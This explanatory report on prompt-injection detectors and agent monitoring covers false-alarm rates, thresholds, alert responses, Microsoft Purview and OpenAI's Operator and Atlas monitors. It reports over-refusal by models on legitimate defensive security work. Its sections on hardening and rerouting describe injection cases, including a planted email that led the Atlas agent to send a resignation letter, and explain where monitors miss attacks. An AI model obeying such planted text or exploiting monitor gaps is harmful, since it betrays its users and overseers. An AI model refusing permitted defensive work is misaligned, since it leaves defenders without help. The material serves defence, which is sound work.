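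False positive rates can be very low for some kinds of misuse. Anthropic's final system of weapons classifiers refused 0.05% of production queries. For prompt injection, Meta publishes Prompt Guard 2's detection rate at a false positive rate of 1%, and that many false alarms would overwhelm the shop's staff.

Operators rarely know their base rate, so *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends calculating precision for a range of plausible rates. At a false positive rate of 0.05%, the shop's precision would be 64% if one message in 1,000 were an attack and 1.8% if one in 100,000 were. The detector's AUC would be the same in both cases, because AUC does not depend on the base rate.

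Detectors that examine the record of an agent's whole run have the same problem. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested one with an AUC of 0.879, using a threshold meant to catch 80% of hijacked runs. When 2% of runs were attacks, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one, a precision of 7.6%. By the formula above, it must have flagged about a fifth of the harmless runs. Its precision was 11.7% when the harmless runs in the test were all ordinary and 3.9% when they were all of a kind that is hard to tell from an attack.

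LLM judges also lose precision when the behavior they look for is rare. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 and other models on finding hidden intentions in language models' answers. Precision fell sharply when 5% of the answers contained a hidden intention, which is still 500 times the shop's base rate.

### Why a high AUC is not enough

The AUC hardly reflects how well a detector performs at very low false positive rates, because the range from 0% to 1% contributes at most 0.01 to the area under the ROC curve. A detector that caught no manipulation attempts at false positive rates up to 1% and all of them at higher rates would have an AUC of 0.99.

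Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, trained several kinds of detector on 694 prompts. These included DeBERTa and RoBERTa, two small language models fine-tuned as classifiers, and a word-frequency detector that uses only the words and word pairs in a prompt. They tested the detectors on held-back prompts from the same sources and on three collections from other sources. One collection mixed real attacks with harmless sentences that contain words typical of attacks. Another, the largest, had 1,993 attacks and 1,993 harmless prompts.

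| Test | Detector | AUC | Caught at 1% false positives | At 5% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sources as training | DeBERTa | 0.986 | 74.4% | 94.5% | 97.2% |
| Attacks and harmless sentences with typical words | Word frequencies | 0.923 | 23.2% | 54.5% | 75.2% |
| Attacks and harmless sentences with typical words | DeBERTa | 0.878 | 35.2% | 60.0% | 64.3% |
| Largest collection | RoBERTa | 0.840 | 10.0% | 30.8% | 47.3% |

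On the sentences with typical words, the word-frequency detector had the higher AUC, but DeBERTa caught more attacks at a false positive rate of 1%. At 10%, the word-frequency detector caught more. An operator who chose by AUC would therefore pick the wrong detector for a strict limit on false alarms.

The gap at 1% is uncertain because that collection had only 339 harmless sentences, so the threshold depended on just three of them. DeBERTa's result also varied widely between the three versions that Akinrele and Gowda trained on different samples. The largest collection gives firmer evidence. In the shop's traffic, RoBERTa's 10.0% would mean catching 10 of the 100 attacks and raising 10,000 false alarms.

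Akinrele and Gowda suspect that the scores are poorly calibrated, meaning that they do not match the real probability of an attack, but they did not test this. They suggest remedies such as temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a constant. This keeps the scores in the same order, so it cannot raise the share of attacks caught at a given false positive rate. It could at most help a threshold chosen on one dataset work on another.

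### False alarms over a session

False alarms accumulate over an agent's steps as they do over the windows of a long document. In Anthropic's March tests, auto mode blocked 0.4% of harmless coding actions. If a session has 100 checked actions and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − 0.004)^100 = 0.33

About a third of such sessions would be interrupted or diverted at least once, compared with 8% of 20-action sessions and 55% of 200-action sessions.

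False alarms within a session are probably not independent, because its actions resemble one another. A developer whose project needs an unusual deployment command may run it many times, and the detector may flag it every time. In 100 sessions of 100 actions each, a rate of 0.4% produces about 40 false alarms. These would affect about 33 sessions if they were independent, but only ten if they came in groups of four. With such grouping, most users would notice nothing, a few could hardly work, and auto mode would be more likely to reach its limit of three refusals in a row.

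*Passing the Test You Trained On* measured accumulation directly. It ran the tool calls that solve each task in AgentDojo and in τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service for a retailer and an airline. It planted no attacks and used no language model, so every tool output was certain to be harmless. Fifteen detectors then scanned the outputs at their default thresholds. These are six of them:

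| Detector | AgentDojo: outputs flagged | AgentDojo: tasks with a flag | τ-bench: outputs flagged | τ-bench: tasks with a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 66.9% | 80.3% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 31.9% | 53.6% | 4.8% | 9.3% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 11.0% | 20.9% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 46.2% | 67.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86 million parameters | 0.6% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
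| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 1.6% |

The AgentDojo tasks average 3.5 outputs. At its per-output error rate, Prompt Guard 1 would flag something in about 74% of tasks of that length if its errors were independent, but it did so in only 53.6%. Some of the difference arises because the tasks vary in length, and the rest suggests that errors cluster in the same tasks.

An operator could not have predicted these rates from how a detector performed on ordinary text. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but 66.9% of the customer-service outputs. However, detectors that raised many false alarms on one agent benchmark tended to raise many on the other. Both benchmarks use invented records in tidy formats, so the exact rates would differ in a real shop.

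### Over-defence

Some detectors flag harmless text because it contains words typical of attacks. Li and Liu (2024) call this over-defence in *InjecGuard*. In their example, a user asks whether it is safe to ignore a warning in some code, and ProtectAI v2 classifies the question as an attack, giving most of its attention to the word "ignore". Such errors come from the training data, where "ignore" is much more common in attacks than in the harmless texts that developers usually collect.

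To measure over-defence, Li and Liu built the NotInject test:

1. They ranked words by frequency in a collection of attacks and in a collection of harmless texts, then picked those that ranked much higher among the attacks.
2. GPT-4o-mini and three reviewers with security expertise removed words that had little to do with attacks.
3. GPT-4o-mini wrote harmless sentences using the remaining words, 113 sentences each with one, two and three of them.
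4. A model and then people checked that all 339 sentences were harmless.

Any flag on NotInject is therefore a false alarm. The next table shows each detector's false alarms and the share of real attacks it caught in two other datasets.

| Detector | NotInject sentences flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 99.1% | 97.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 43.4% | 48.6% |
| Lakera Guard, a commercial service | 12.4% | 53.2% |
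| GPT-4o as a judge | 13.3% | 79.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 28.3% |
| InjecGuard | 12.7% | 77.4% |

Prompt Guard 1 flagged almost all the harmless requests as well as the attacks, so its 97.1% detection rate doesn't show that it can tell them apart. Llama Guard 3 rarely flagged a harmless request but missed most of the attacks.

InjecGuard is Li and Liu's own detector. After a first round of training, they tested it on each token in its vocabulary separately. A single token cannot be an attack, so any token it flagged showed a bias. They then had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless sentences with the flagged tokens, added these to the training data and retrained the detector from scratch. This cut the share of NotInject sentences it flagged from 35.7% to 12.7%, and it caught slightly more attacks.

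The remedy does not carry over to tool outputs. *Passing the Test You Trained On* found that InjecGuard returned the same scores as PIGuard on every text tested, and that PIGuard flagged 29.5% of AgentDojo's harmless outputs. PIGuard gave the maximum score of 1.00 to a message saying only that a password had been updated.

In such cases the format of the text seems to matter more than any particular word. Removing the field names from tool outputs and leaving only the values reduced PIGuard's false positive rate from 20.0% to 6.7%, with almost no change in the share of attacks it caught. Another detector, Sheltron, accepts a label for the source of a text. Labelling the customer-service outputs as tool results instead of "other" reduced its false positive rate from 85.6% to 4.4%. An operator can make such changes with little effort, but they did not make a poor detector effective. With the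 field names removed and the threshold set for 1% false positives, PIGuard caught 3.0% of the attacks.

Newer models do better on NotInject, though some still flag harmless sentences for containing words typical of attacks. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Granite flagged 1.77% of the sentences with one such word and 10.62% of those with three. Qwen3Guard's rate rose from 0% to 3.54%, while LLaDA-Guard, the paper's own model, flagged none.

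Shire and Kim used a harder test, with 1,472 harmless prompts about subjects such as security and system prompts. They took 872 from public collections of instructions and chatbot conversations and wrote the other 600 to resemble attacks. Their best detector had an F1 score of 0.988 on ordinary test data, but it flagged 31.4% of the public prompts and 48.1% of the ones they wrote. A simple list of attack patterns flagged 22.9% of the harmless security prompts and caught only 3.5% of the attacks in the ordinary test data.

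Raising the threshold would not have solved the problem of false alarms. In one training run, the best detector gave 32.1% of the harmless prompts a score of at least 0.9, and few prompts scored between 0.1 and 0.9. Shire and Kim tried every threshold, and each one that kept the F1 score at 0.95 or above flagged at least 22.6% of the public prompts, on average over five runs. Adding harmless security examples to the training data almost eliminated false alarms on the prompts Shire and Kim had written, but most of the false alarms on the public prompts remained. They have not tested whether training examples more like the public prompts would help.

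### Who is flagged most

An average false positive rate can hide a much higher rate for a small group of users. Suppose 1% of an agent's users work in security, and the detector flags 30% of their harmless messages and 0.1% of everyone else's. The overall rate is about 0.4%, and three quarters of the false alarms fall on the security staff.

Detectors can also flag people who quote attacks. A customer who forwards a scam email to the shop and asks whether it is genuine sends the same words as the scammer. Teachers, journalists and researchers also quote attacks when they write about prompt injection, which is why most of Google's matches for injection phrases on the public web were harmless.

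The subject or style of a text can cause false alarms even if the text does not mention attacks. Two of Shire and Kim's detectors flagged about 25% of harmless legal texts, but only about 1% or less of medical and financial ones. One detector's rate on legal texts varied greatly between training runs, so that figure is only a rough estimate.

There is less evidence about people who write in languages other than English. Shire and Kim tested only English. The smaller version of Prompt Guard 2 has a lower AUC in other languages than in English, but the AUC does not separate misses from false alarms. A shop with customers in several countries would have to measure the false positive rate for each language, because a threshold chosen on English mail may not suit other languages.

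### Refused cyber-security work

The models themselves also refuse some requests from security staff. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, studied 2,390 legitimate prompts from the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the prompts. They refused 43.8% of requests to harden a system and 34.3% of requests to analyse malware, but none of the requests to analyse logs.

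Prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" were refused 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for other prompts. But these rates imply that only about 120 prompts contained such words, and that they account for roughly 37 of the 291 refusals. Campbell and colleagues also found that a prompt's embedding, which represents its meaning, predicted refusals much better than the listed words did.

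Telling the model that the work was authorised made it more likely to refuse. It refused 21.8% of prompts with such a statement, against 11.6% of the rest. When the researchers reworded the refused prompts to remove the statement, the refusal rate on the same tasks fell to 13.7%. The rate was highest, at 50.0%, for prompts that combined a claim of authorisation with words such as "exploit", but the published rates imply that there were only about ten of these. Attackers often falsely claim authority, so an honest claim looks suspicious. An operator can avoid the problem by recording who is authorised in the account system, rather than relying on what users claim in their prompts.

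These results come from 2024 models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3), and current models may behave differently. They measure trained refusals, with vague, unhelpful answers counted as refusals, rather than a separate detector's flags. The findings still matter for agents because if the model refuses while an agent is responding to a break-in, the agent may fail without anyone noticing, whereas a person can rephrase a refused request.

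*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) argues that banning whole topics restricts defenders too much and fails easily when requests are disguised or split up. It proposes judging a request's technical content on five dimensions: how much it contributes to an attack, how risky that attack would be, how technically complex the request is, how much it helps defenders, and how often legitimate users make such requests. The last dimension accounts for the base rate, because a rule against something defenders request every day will mostly block defenders.

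### Choosing a threshold

The operator can start from the number of false alarms its staff can investigate. If the shop receives 10,000 messages a day and staff can investigate ten false alarms a day, the false positive rate can be at most 0.1%. The operator then runs the detector on 30,000 recent messages and sets the threshold just below the 30 highest scores. Someone has to read these 30 messages because some may be real attacks. At a base rate of 0.01%, about three of the 30,000 messages are attacks, and a good detector will score them near the top.

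The sample of harmless requests has to be large. With 30 false alarms above the threshold, the true rate is probably between 0.07% and 0.14%. For Biswas's thresholds, which rested on about four harmless prompts each, the true rate could be from about 0.3% to over 2%.

Before the detector blocks anything, the operator can run it silently on live traffic, as Anthropic did in its shadow deployment. The detector's mistakes then don't affect customers, and the operator can look for patterns in the flags, such as a courier's standard email footer that triggers the detector every time. A silent run does not measure the miss rate, because nobody knows which unflagged messages were attacks. To estimate it, the operator has to add known attacks to a copy of the traffic.

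The threshold needs rechecking whenever the developer retrains the detector. Shire and Kim trained the same detector five times, changing only the random numbers used in training. The five versions performed about equally well, but the threshold with the best F1 score ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. An operator who kept the old threshold after an update could see a very different share of messages flagged.

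#### Weighing the two errors

The cost of a threshold is

cost = missed attacks · cost of a miss + false alarms · cost of a false alarm

Suppose the shop can choose between two thresholds for its million messages. The lower one catches 90% of attacks with a false positive rate of 1%, and the higher one catches 70% with a rate of 0.05%.

| Threshold | Missed attacks | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | 10 | about 10,000 |
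| Higher | 30 | about 500 |

The lower threshold stops 20 more attacks but causes about 9,500 more false alarms. It is worth choosing only if a missed attack costs more than about 475 false alarms, or about $950 if each false alarm takes $2 of staff time. The higher threshold is better against customers who want an undeserved $90 refund, and the lower one is better if a missed attack could expose the customer list. Including the annoyance to honest customers, which is harder to price, would raise the break-even point.

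If the detector's score were the true probability of an attack, the operator could calculate the threshold directly:

threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a false alarm costs $2 and a missed attack costs $950, the detector should flag any request with more than a 0.2% chance of being an attack. Classifier scores are rarely true probabilities, so operators usually have to compare thresholds by counting the errors each one produces, as in the table.

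#### Reading and acting

One threshold for the whole agent is seldom the best choice, because errors do more harm at some steps than at others. According to *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, for example, more false alarms may be justified for a callback before a large transfer than for blocking routine calls. The paper also notes that checking only high-value decisions can raise the base rate among the items checked. Suppose 20,000 of the shop's million messages lead to a refund above $50, and 80 of the 100 attacks are among them. A detector that catches 90% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1% would then flag 72 attacks and about 200 harmless refunds. Its precision would be 27%, compared with 0.9% if it checked every message. The other 20 attacks would need a different safeguard, such as a limit on the number of small refunds per customer.

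If flagged text is removed, the detector needs a lower false alarm rate for what the agent reads than for what it does, because the agent reads far more items than it acts on. The shop could set a high threshold for discarding an email and a lower one for adding a warning, as auto mode does.

An irreversible action, such as emailing a file to a stranger, justifies a low threshold, because a wrongly flagged email only has to wait for staff approval. The shop can set a somewhat higher threshold for refunds, as long as it can still cancel the payment before the money leaves its account.

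## What happens after a detector raises an alert?

Adding a needless warning to an email does almost no harm, but wrongly suspending an account may lose the customer. If the alert comes after the agent has begun to act, responses also differ in how much harm they can still prevent.

### Seven responses

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | What gets through if the alert is late |
|---|---|---|
| Block the message or action | The task fails, or the agent has to find another way | Every step the agent took before the block |
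| Remove the suspect text | The agent loses information it may need | Anything the agent did after reading the text |
| Warn the agent | A little extra text and perhaps needless caution | Anything the agent did before the warning |
| Ask the user | An interruption, and less careful answers to later questions | Any action that has already run |
| Pass the request to a more restricted model | A weaker answer and some delay | The part of the answer already sent |
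| Log for review | A reviewer's time | The whole attack, because logging stops nothing |
| Suspend the account | The user or agent can do no work at all until someone steps in | Everything before the suspension |

Some products offer only part of this list. Glean, which sells AI search and agents to businesses, lets administrators set each policy to "block and fail", which stops the agent's run, or "flag for review", which lets it continue. Both log a finding. At the online shop, blocking would let anyone halt refunds by sending a hostile email, while flagging would let a fraudulent refund go out before anyone opened the log. Claude Code's auto mode is a compromise between the two, because it refuses an action but tells the agent why and lets it try a safer one.

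An agent can cause further trouble if it doesn't know its action was blocked. Microsoft's data loss prevention software can stop an agent's email if it contains sensitive data. But Microsoft's *Decide where policies need agent-specific configuration* warns that agents in Agent 365, its service for managing workplace agents, receive no notice and carry on. The shop's agent might then tell a customer that it had sent her photo to the courier when the email never left. Microsoft expects the agent's owner to find such broken workflows by checking the alerts.

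Alerts can also come late because of how developers run a check. OpenAI lets them run an input check before the agent starts, or alongside the agent to save time. If they run together, the agent may call a tool before the check stops it. That is acceptable for an agent that looks up opening hours but not for one that pays refunds. A check can also fail to run, for example because someone mistyped a model's name in the settings. By default, OpenAI's Guardrails library then reports that the check found nothing, and the request goes through. A strict mode raises an error instead. Operators who keep the default need another way to notice failed checks.

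Asking the user can stop an attack that no detector has flagged. OpenAI trained Operator, a web-browsing agent it released in January 2025, to ask for confirmation before steps such as sending an email. According to OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), in a test of 607 tasks the agent asked in an average of 92% of the cases where it should have. The model itself decided when to ask, so text that misled it could also have kept it from asking. Watch mode, which did not depend on the model's judgement, paused the agent on sensitive sites such as webmail whenever the user became inactive or left the page, so users had to keep watching there.

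Suspending a customer blocks future attempts as well as the current one, which helps when the customer keeps rewording the same fraudulent request. Operators can also suspend agents. Microsoft Entra, which controls access to a company's systems, can automatically cut off an agent it rates as high risk, according to the software vendor AdminDroid. But suspending the shop's only agent would stop service for every customer, so a false alarm about the agent would do far more harm than one about a single customer.

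### Passing the request to another model

Anthropic and OpenAI send some flagged requests to another model instead of refusing them. Anthropic limits access to its strongest models' abilities in fields such as cyber-attacks and biology, but a less capable model can still help a user whose question was harmless. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describe the current rules.

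| Model the user chose | Subject of the flagged request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 or 5.1 | Offensive cyber-security | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Fable 5 or 5.1 | Biology that could also serve a weapon | Opus 5 answers |
| Opus 5 or 5.5 | Offensive cyber-security | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Opus 5.5 | Biology that could also serve a weapon | Opus 5 answers |
| Opus 5.5 | Some work on building leading language models | Opus 5 answers |
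| Opus 5 or 5.5 | Attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning | Anthropic blocks the request |

Anthropic's own apps switch a flagged conversation to a weaker model by default and notify the user. The conversation stays on that model until the user switches back, which may trigger the detector again because the flagged message is still in the conversation. If the user has turned automatic switching off, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead.

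Developers who build agents on Anthropic's programming interface have to turn on fallback to a substitute model. Until they do, a flagged request returns a response that is technically successful but marked as a refusal, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. If an agent's software doesn't check for that mark, it could treat an empty reply as a finished step. Developers can let Anthropic pick the substitute model or name up to three themselves. If the substitute is overloaded, the request is still refused.

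A flag can also come partway through a response. If the software is showing the response as the model writes it, the substitute model continues from the text already on the screen. Anthropic tells developers to remove from the conversation's history any tool call that the first model requested before the switch, but software that runs each call as soon as it appears may already have run it.

A false alarm here gives the user a weaker answer. Anthropic tells security professionals who use the Fable models to expect frequent switches. It charges for some requests that it refuses before any output, but only in subjects where it measures few false positives. These include biology but not cyber-security, which suggests that false alarms are more common in security work, though Anthropic gives no false-alarm rates. The checks also cover files, search results and saved memory, so a document written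 by a stranger can cause a switch even if the user's request was innocent.

Starting with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from early 2026, OpenAI rerouted flagged requests. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, affected accounts could regain access to the model by joining its Trusted Access programme, and OpenAI planned to move from checking whole accounts to checking single requests. When a whole account is restricted, one mistake affects all of an honest user's later work. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model*, reports that security engineers received warnings for ordinary defensive tasks, such as assessing a known flaw in a software library. The warnings slowed responses and sometimes blocked the work. This is one practitioner's account, and it doesn't show how common the problem was.

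Rerouting to another model is a poor response to prompt injection because the substitute would read the same planted email, and an older or weaker model may be easier to mislead. Rerouting makes sense when a model has dangerous knowledge, but the shop is at risk because of the actions its agent is allowed to take.

### Watching an agent over weeks

Microsoft Purview, a set of tools for protecting company data, monitors agents with two functions that companies also use for employees. Insider Risk Management scores behaviour over time, and Communication Compliance examines individual conversations.

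Microsoft's Insider Risk Management starts scoring after a triggering event, such as an agent sending data outside the company. Administrators can continue scoring for 1 to 30 days after the event and include up to 90 days of earlier activity from the audit log, or 10 days for email. For agents, Microsoft's *Configure agent-specific risk detection controls* recommends the Risky AI usage template, which checks for injection attacks aimed at the agent, sensitive information in prompts, and protected material in responses.

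Communication Compliance scans messages between people and agents for harassment, threats and sensitive information. It could flag a single insulting reply to a customer, which would barely change a score based on weeks of activity. It is less suited to detecting that an agent has sent far more files than usual if the accompanying messages contain none of these things.

Purview policies apply to lists of users and groups. An Agent 365 agent has its own identity, so a policy written for the sales team doesn't cover the team's agent until an administrator adds it. The audit log records the agent's activity automatically, but Microsoft requires companies to add the agent to most other policies as they would a user. Otherwise, Insider Risk Management doesn't score the logged activity.

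Microsoft's *Insider risk management for risky agents* (2025) announced a policy that applies automatically to agents built in Foundry or Copilot Studio, two Microsoft platforms for making agents. According to Microsoft, the policy responds to risky prompts, sensitive responses, visits to risky websites, files shared outside the company and activity above the agent's usual level for the day. Companies can adjust or delete it. Microsoft (2026) scheduled the general release of Insider Risk Management for agents for mid-June to the end of July 2026.

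#### What a single message cannot show

If the shop's agent normally opens 15 customer records a day and one day opens 400, the total looks wrong even though no single record does. The order of events can also be a clue: reading a customer list and emailing a stranger are each normal, but an agent that emails a stranger right after reading the list may be leaking data. Purview's risk factors include cumulative data transfers, sequences of risky steps and activity that is unusual for the user.

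Comparing an agent with its own past can raise false alarms, for example if a holiday sale doubles the number of records it opens. It can also miss fraud by one person, because the agent serves many people. If the agent pays 300 refunds a day, three fraudulent ones raise the total by 1%, which nobody would notice. Three refunds to the same customer in a day would stand out, so the shop needs to count by customer as well as by agent.

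This kind of monitoring is also slow. Investigators can request an activity report on a single user, but data takes about 48 hours to appear in it, and the report may take another 10 hours, according to Microsoft's *Investigate insider risk management activities*. The reports can help the shop find out what an attacker took, but they come too late to stop the attacker from taking the customer list.

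### Which alerts people read

Purview combines all of a user's flagged activity into one alert, so reviewers don't have to open 100 separate alerts about one persistent person. Each alert's score depends on the type of activity, how often it occurred and the user's history. The software uses the score to rate the alert's severity as low, medium or high, and the severity can rise if nobody reviews the alert and risky activity continues. Reviewers either dismiss the alert as harmless or confirm it and open a case.

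A severity order should reflect the possible damage as well as the chance that an alert is real. Say that the shop has one alert with an 80% chance of being a $90 refund fraud and another with a 5% chance of being a leak that would cost $50,000. The expected losses are

0.80 · $90 = $72

0.05 · $50,000 = $2,500

The shop should investigate the unlikely leak before the refund frauds. But if the staff work strictly in this order and the queue never empties, they never reach the frauds. Reserving some time for randomly chosen low-severity alerts would show whether the ranking is causing them to miss a real problem.

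Microsoft's *Investigate insider risk alerts with Security Copilot and AI agents* describes an AI agent that sorts alerts and presents the riskiest first. This could help a team with a long queue. But the agent is another language model whose mistakes can hide an alert, so a company should have people check some of the alerts it ranks low.

When a badly configured rule floods the queue, Purview may delay new alerts, and reviewers can dismiss up to 400 at a time. Bulk dismissal is sensible if one harmless cause explains all the alerts. But teams may want to use dismissals as training labels, and if a reviewer dismisses 400 alerts without reading them, those labels could train the next version of a detector to ignore a real attack.

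Communication Compliance lets administrators set the percentage of matching conversations that reviewers see. Sampling is a good way to estimate how many flags are false, but a poor way to catch individual attacks. If 10 of 2,000 flagged conversations are real attacks and reviewers read a random 5%, the chance that they see at least one is

1 − 0.95^10 = 0.40

Random samples of unflagged traffic are even less useful. If the detector misses 10 of the 100 attacks in the shop's million messages, a random sample of 1,000 unflagged messages has about a 1% chance of containing one of them. Reviewers would probably find more missed attacks by reading messages that scored just below the threshold.

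### The privacy cost of keeping conversations

A reviewer usually has to read the conversation to judge whether an alert is real, so the operator has to store it. Purview keeps users' prompts and the agents' responses in the user's mailbox, where authorised investigators can search and export them. A company can set a retention period after which Purview deletes them. If several retention rules apply, Purview uses the longest period.

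Purview replaces usernames with pseudonyms by default in Insider Risk Management and Communication Compliance, and it limits who can see what. These measures do less to protect the text itself, since a customer who explains why she is returning a medical device may give her name, address and illness in one message. The stored conversations are also a target, because a thief who breaks into the archive gets everything customers told the agent.

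Shorter retention reduces this exposure but also limits investigations. If the shop deletes conversations after a week, an alert based on 90 days of activity will point to messages that no longer exist. The shop could keep flagged conversations longer than the rest, but it would then also keep the most sensitive false alarms longer.

Some functions can work without the conversation's text. After Anthropic's interface passes a conversation to another model, it records the choice for about an hour by storing the model's name and a hash, a code computed from the text. The software can use the hash to recognise the conversation when it continues, but a reviewer can't use it to judge whether the original flag was right.

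### How detectors are updated

Developers update a detector after it misses an attack, users report a false alarm, or testers invent a new attack. Changing a rule or a judge's policy is quick, while a small classifier has to be retrained. Developers then have to test the new version on old attacks, which it may have become worse at catching, and on harmless text, which it may now flag more often.

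Companies also update detectors to reduce false alarms. Anthropic asks users to report wrongly blocked requests and uses the reports to narrow its safeguards. It updated the biology classifier for its Fable models on 6 August 2026 in its own apps and platform, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services to follow. For a time, the same harmless question could have had different results depending on where an operator ran the model.

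#### The Operator monitor

The prompt injection monitor in OpenAI's Operator examined the screen while the agent worked and paused the agent when it detected a possible attack. OpenAI reports that after testers found new attacks in one red-teaming session, it raised the monitor's detection rate from 79% to 99% in one day.

The final version caught 76 of the 77 attempts that OpenAI had collected from such sessions. The one it missed was a borderline case that did not mislead Operator. Because the sample is small, the true detection rate on similar attacks could be anywhere from about 93% to almost 100%. If the earlier 79% was measured on the same 77 attempts, the update caught about 15 more of them.

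The one-day improvement is impressive, but it measures how quickly OpenAI could respond to attacks it already knew about. OpenAI doesn't say whether it had adjusted the monitor using the same attempts, and the system card contains no test on attacks that testers found later. Apollo Research's later test of auto mode was more informative because it included attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

OpenAI reports a precision of 90% for the final monitor but gives no figure for the earlier version, so the improvement's effect on false alarms is unknown. Precision also depends on the share of attacks in the test. Separately, the monitor flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or 0.34%. Combining these 46 false alarms with the 76 attacks it caught would give a precision of 62%, and real browsing contains a much smaller share of attacks, which would lower precision further. If errors were independent,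 about 29% of harmless tasks with 100 screens would pause at least once. The user could check the screen and resume, so a pause is less disruptive than a failed task.

OpenAI's more recent figures for Auto-review concern proposed actions instead of screens, so they don't show whether screen monitoring has improved.

#### Hardening ChatGPT Atlas

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an update cycle that runs without waiting for human testers. Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can act on the user's behalf. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack this agent, rewarding the model for successful attempts.

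The attacking model sends a proposed injection to a simulator, which runs the Atlas agent against it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacking model uses this record to revise the injection, repeating the process several times before submitting a final version. OpenAI doesn't show the agent's reasoning to outsiders, which gives its own attacker an advantage over real ones.

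In one example, the attacker put an email in a user's inbox with instructions to resign. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and instead sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter. OpenAI reports that the attacker also found strategies that had not appeared in its human red-teaming campaign or in outside reports.

OpenAI trains new versions of the agent's model to ignore attacks that have succeeded, and in December 2025 it announced that it had released one such version to all Atlas users. It also uses records of these attacks to improve monitors, the safety instructions in the model's context and other safeguards. It can use techniques seen in real attacks in the same way.

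The post is good evidence that automated testing can find serious failures before outsiders report them. But it gives no success rates for the attacks before and after the update and no detection rates for the monitors, so it doesn't show how much safer Atlas became. Even a fall in successful attacks would not by itself have shown that the monitors got better, because the update improved both the model and the safeguards around it. OpenAI expects attackers to keep adapting and doubts that anyone will ever fully solve prompt injection.
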